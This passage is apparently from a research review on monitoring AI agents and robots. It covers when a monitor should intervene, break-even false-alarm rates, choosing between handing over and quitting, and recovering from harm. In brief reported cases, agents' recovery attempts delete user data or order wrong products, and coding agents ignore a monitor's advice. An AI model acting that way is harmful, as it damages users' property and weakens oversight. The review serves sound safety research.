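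Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial on about 50 tasks, with and without the monitor, to measure two rates. The recovery rate is the share of failures that the intervention turns into successes, and the disruption rate is the share of successes that it turns into failures. Intervening helps if

failure rate > disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate).

In a trial on simulated household tasks, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate 56%, so intervening would help only if the agent's failure rate exceeded a threshold of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, which implies a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 4.5 percentage points. In the full test, adding warnings gained 2.8 points. The trial's estimate was in the right direction, though its disruption rate came from the few runs in which the agent would have succeeded.

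These agents responded poorly to correction, but the coding agents that worked with HiSentinel seemed able to ignore much of its bad advice. Someone installing a monitor therefore can't assume that a disruption rate measured on one agent will hold for another.

### How many false alarms can a robot afford?

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculate a break-even false-alarm rate for monitors of robots. In their simulations, a robot arm moves objects under the control of a model that takes in camera images and written instructions. An alarm stops the attempt, and someone resets the scene so that the robot can try again. The false-alarm rate is the share of otherwise successful attempts that the monitor stops. Acting on the alarms saves money or time overall only if this rate is below

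φ = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *hc*(*T* − *t*) / (1 + *C* − *cg*).

All costs are in units of one reset. The values below are for a robot running the OpenVLA-OFT model, with a monitor that raises an alarm when the robot's hand has barely moved for a while.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | share of attempts that fail | 0.137 |
| *h* | share of failures that trigger an alarm | 0.879 |
| *c* | cost of one step | 0.00103 |
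| *T* | length of a failed attempt | 220 steps |
| *t* | average time of the alarm in a failed attempt | step 133 |
| *C* | expected cost of finishing the task from a fresh start, without a monitor | 0.297 |
| *g* | steps that a false alarm cuts off a successful attempt | 54 |

The numerator is the average saving per failure, 0.879 × 0.00103 × 87 ≈ 0.079. The denominator is the loss from a false alarm, which is one reset plus another attempt, minus the steps not taken: 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 ≈ 1.241. There are about 0.159 failures for every success, so

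φ = 0.159 × 0.079 / 1.241 ≈ 1.0%.

The team had set the monitor to stop 5% of successful attempts, but on new attempts it stopped 7.25% of the successful ones. It therefore lost more than it saved. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would lose more than it saved if its false-alarm rate exceeded about 3%.

The limit is so strict because a failure in these simulations breaks nothing and only wastes time, as the robot keeps trying until its 220 steps run out. Suppose instead that each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and that every correct alarm came in time to prevent it. The saving per failure would rise to about 0.96 and the loss per false alarm to about 1.40, so the break-even rate would be roughly 11%. The same monitor, at 7.25%, would then be worth having.

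### Which monitors passed?

Without such damage, none of the monitors in the main tests did better than using no monitor. The tests used OpenVLA-OFT and a second robot model, π0.5.

| What the monitor measures | Robot model | Extra cost per finished task, in resets |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the hand last moved much | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.084 |
| Sudden changes in the commands | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.056 |
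| Sudden changes in the commands | π0.5 | 0.070 |
| Disagreement between repeated choices of the next action | π0.5 | 0.024 |
| The robot model's internal states | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.499 |

The monitor in the last row ranked attempts well by risk, but on new tasks it stopped 26.5% of the attempts that would have succeeded, instead of the intended 5%. A rule that stopped every unfinished attempt at step 168 was only 0.004 resets worse than never intervening, a smaller gap than for any monitor in the table.

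These monitors would have passed 61 of 75 comparisons on the usual measures of detection and timing, but they passed none of 15 on cost. Some of the detection scores are inflated because every failed attempt lasted exactly 220 steps, so a program that only counted steps could identify the failures perfectly once the attempts had ended.

No monitor in the main tests was clearly better than having none, but monitors did better where failures were common. On a deliberately weakened robot, a monitor of internal states saved money in three of six evaluations, with the biggest saving where 34% of attempts failed. Replacing the reset with a short scripted manoeuvre also cut the extra cost to between a third and a thirteenth of what it had been. In this manoeuvre, the robot pauses, sometimes puts down what it is holding, and backs away.

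The manoeuvre also changed how late an intervention could still work. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the state of the simulation at regular intervals and restarted it several times from each saved point. Only 14 of 66 failed attempts had a point from which the robot still had about an even chance of success if left to continue. The number rose to 34 when the manoeuvre was also available. In the 13 failures where both options had such a point, the last one came a median of 40 steps later with the manoeuvre. The last step at which a failure can be prevented therefore depends on which interventions the observer has. However, on one of the weakened robots, the manoeuvre reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51.

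### Equal risk, unequal benefit

Many monitors estimate the risk of failure and act once it passes a threshold. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey, explain when this works. They define the benefit of an intervention *i* after a prefix *H* as

A*ᵢ*(*H*) = expected value if the observer does *i* − expected value if the agent continues.

Intervening whenever the risk passes a threshold is the best policy only if the benefit of intervening rises with the risk. It does in the classic case of a classifier that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. Declining avoids a possible mistake, so its benefit is the risk of a mistake minus the penalty. With an agent, the benefit also depends on whether the intervention can still change the outcome.

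Suppose a user asks an agent to email a confidential report to Sam, and the address book contains two Sams. Asking the user which one they meant does 1 unit of harm, and sending the report to the wrong Sam does 100.

| Situation | Risk of harm now | Risk after asking | Benefit of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft is addressed to the less likely Sam | 0.8 | 0.05 | 74 |
| The agent has already sent it to that Sam | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 |
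| The draft is addressed to the more likely Sam | 0.2 | 0.01 | 18 |

A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would ask only in the first two situations, when it should ask in the first and third. Better risk estimates would not fix this, because the true risk is the same in the first two. The table leaves out damage control, which asking might still help with after the email has been sent.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed an agent's runs on text-based household tasks up to a chosen step, then tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Cases where handing over was best were mixed with cases where quitting was best across the whole range of scores.

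A controller trained to predict how well an intervention would turn out had a regret (the average shortfall from the best available choice) of 0.09, compared with 0.51 for an otherwise identical controller trained to predict failure. Recalibrating a different score, the agent's confidence, cut that score's average error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret unchanged.

The advantage survived a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the expert:

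| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| Choose by the predicted results of each action | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

This is strong evidence for training monitors on what interventions achieve, at least where an intervention can achieve something. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer. Even in the live test, the better controller scored only 0.03 above quitting every task immediately, on a scale where a success counts +1, a failure −1 and quitting 0. Training also requires an environment that can be rewound, which is easy for a text world but not for a company's email.

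### What can be done after the harm?

An intervention that comes too late to prevent harm may still limit it. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a planning problem. In the paper's example, an agent installs a software update from the vendor's official server without knowing that an attacker has taken over the server. The computer becomes part of a network of hijacked machines. The agent could cut the network connection, remove the update, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password.

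In the formal model, a recovery τ is a sequence of actions that starts in a harmful state and ends in a safe one. A reward R(τ) measures how good people would consider the whole recovery, including its speed and side effects. The agent should choose the policy π that maximizes the expected reward,

max E[R(τ)], provided that the final state is safe.

The model applies only after the harm has been detected. In the model, a state is safe if the harm has been reduced as far as possible, even if some damage is permanent. In the phishing case, the attacker can't be made to forget the password, but changing it makes the stolen one useless.

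To find out what people value, Li and colleagues first had 20 people with programming skills explain their choices between recovery plans. Their answers yielded eight criteria:

- how completely the plan deals with the harm
- how well it sticks to the main problem
- how likely it is to work
- how quickly someone can carry it out
- whether it prevents a recurrence
- whether it avoids new harm
- how well it keeps people informed
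- whether it respects the user's choices.

A larger group then compared 1,130 pairs of plans. They generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones, but priorities varied with the situation. For example, keeping people informed mattered more in mental health support. On the 130 pairs that two people judged, agreement was only slightly better than chance (κ = 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An agent that follows the average preference will therefore often choose a plan its own user wouldn't.

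The researchers used these judgments to train a small model that picks the best of ten proposed plans. They tested it on BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on a simulated desktop, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 carrying out the plans. According to a statistical model fitted to human judgments of the results, people would prefer recoveries that used the small model's picks to those of the unaided agent 67% of the time. The figure was 61% when a general-purpose model picked the plan using the written criteria. These percentages don't measure how much of the harm the recoveries undid.

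A recovery can also make things worse. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined agents whose code had failed after making some of its intended changes. In 30 of 143 cases, the agent's attempt to recover caused harm that remained at the end of the run. Two thirds of these recoveries repeated something the agent had already done, and others deleted the user's data or ordered the wrong product. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends finding out what happened before trying again. For instance, if a payment request gets no reply, the agent should check with the payment service whether the payment went through. The survey also warns that an action meant to offset the harm can fail.

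### How reversibility changes the best moment

If someone can undo most of the harm, the observer can wait for better evidence. The loss from acting late is then the effort of recovery plus any remaining damage. Suppose a stolen password would cause a loss of 100, and changing it promptly prevents 95% of that loss but takes effort equivalent to a loss of 2. The total loss from acting late is then 2 + 5 = 7.

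Under the expected-cost rule for when to warn, recovery raises the threshold from 0.02 to 0.25. Both figures assume that a warning has a cost of 1 and that a person on a harmful course has a 50% chance of typing the password at the next step.

That calculation assumes somebody always notices the theft in time. If that happens in only half of cases, the average loss is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 100 = 53.5, and the threshold falls back to about 0.04. Most of the benefit of reversibility therefore depends on reliably detecting the harmful action afterward. Recovery also has a deadline, in this case the attacker's first login.

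Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with emailing the wrong person, which may not be. They note that handing a decision to someone else is most useful before the agent commits to an action. An observer could therefore let an agent open files and write drafts with little interference, then check strictly before it sends anything. StepSafe's training scores do not distinguish between actions that are easy to reverse and those that may not be.

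The observer's designers can also make more actions reversible. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns the agent and its environment to an earlier checkpoint while keeping a record of what went wrong. This works for files and programs under the system's control. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that very few systems can undo effects on the outside world, such as a payment. For those, designers can add a short delay before the action takes effect, so that it can still be cancelled. If outgoing emails wait for a minute, an alarm 30 seconds after the agent presses Send still leaves time to stop the email.
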